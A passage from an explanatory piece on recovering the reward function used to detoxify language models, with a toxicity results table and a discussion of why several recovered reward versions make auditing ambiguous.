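|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| original reward function | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| recovered reward function | 6.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the original, though the original had barely changed the larger model. However, over 60 rounds of fitting, eight versions of the reward for the smaller model sorted sentences about equally well but gave very different scores, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. An auditor trying to identify the reward function the developers used would need further evidence to choose between the versions.
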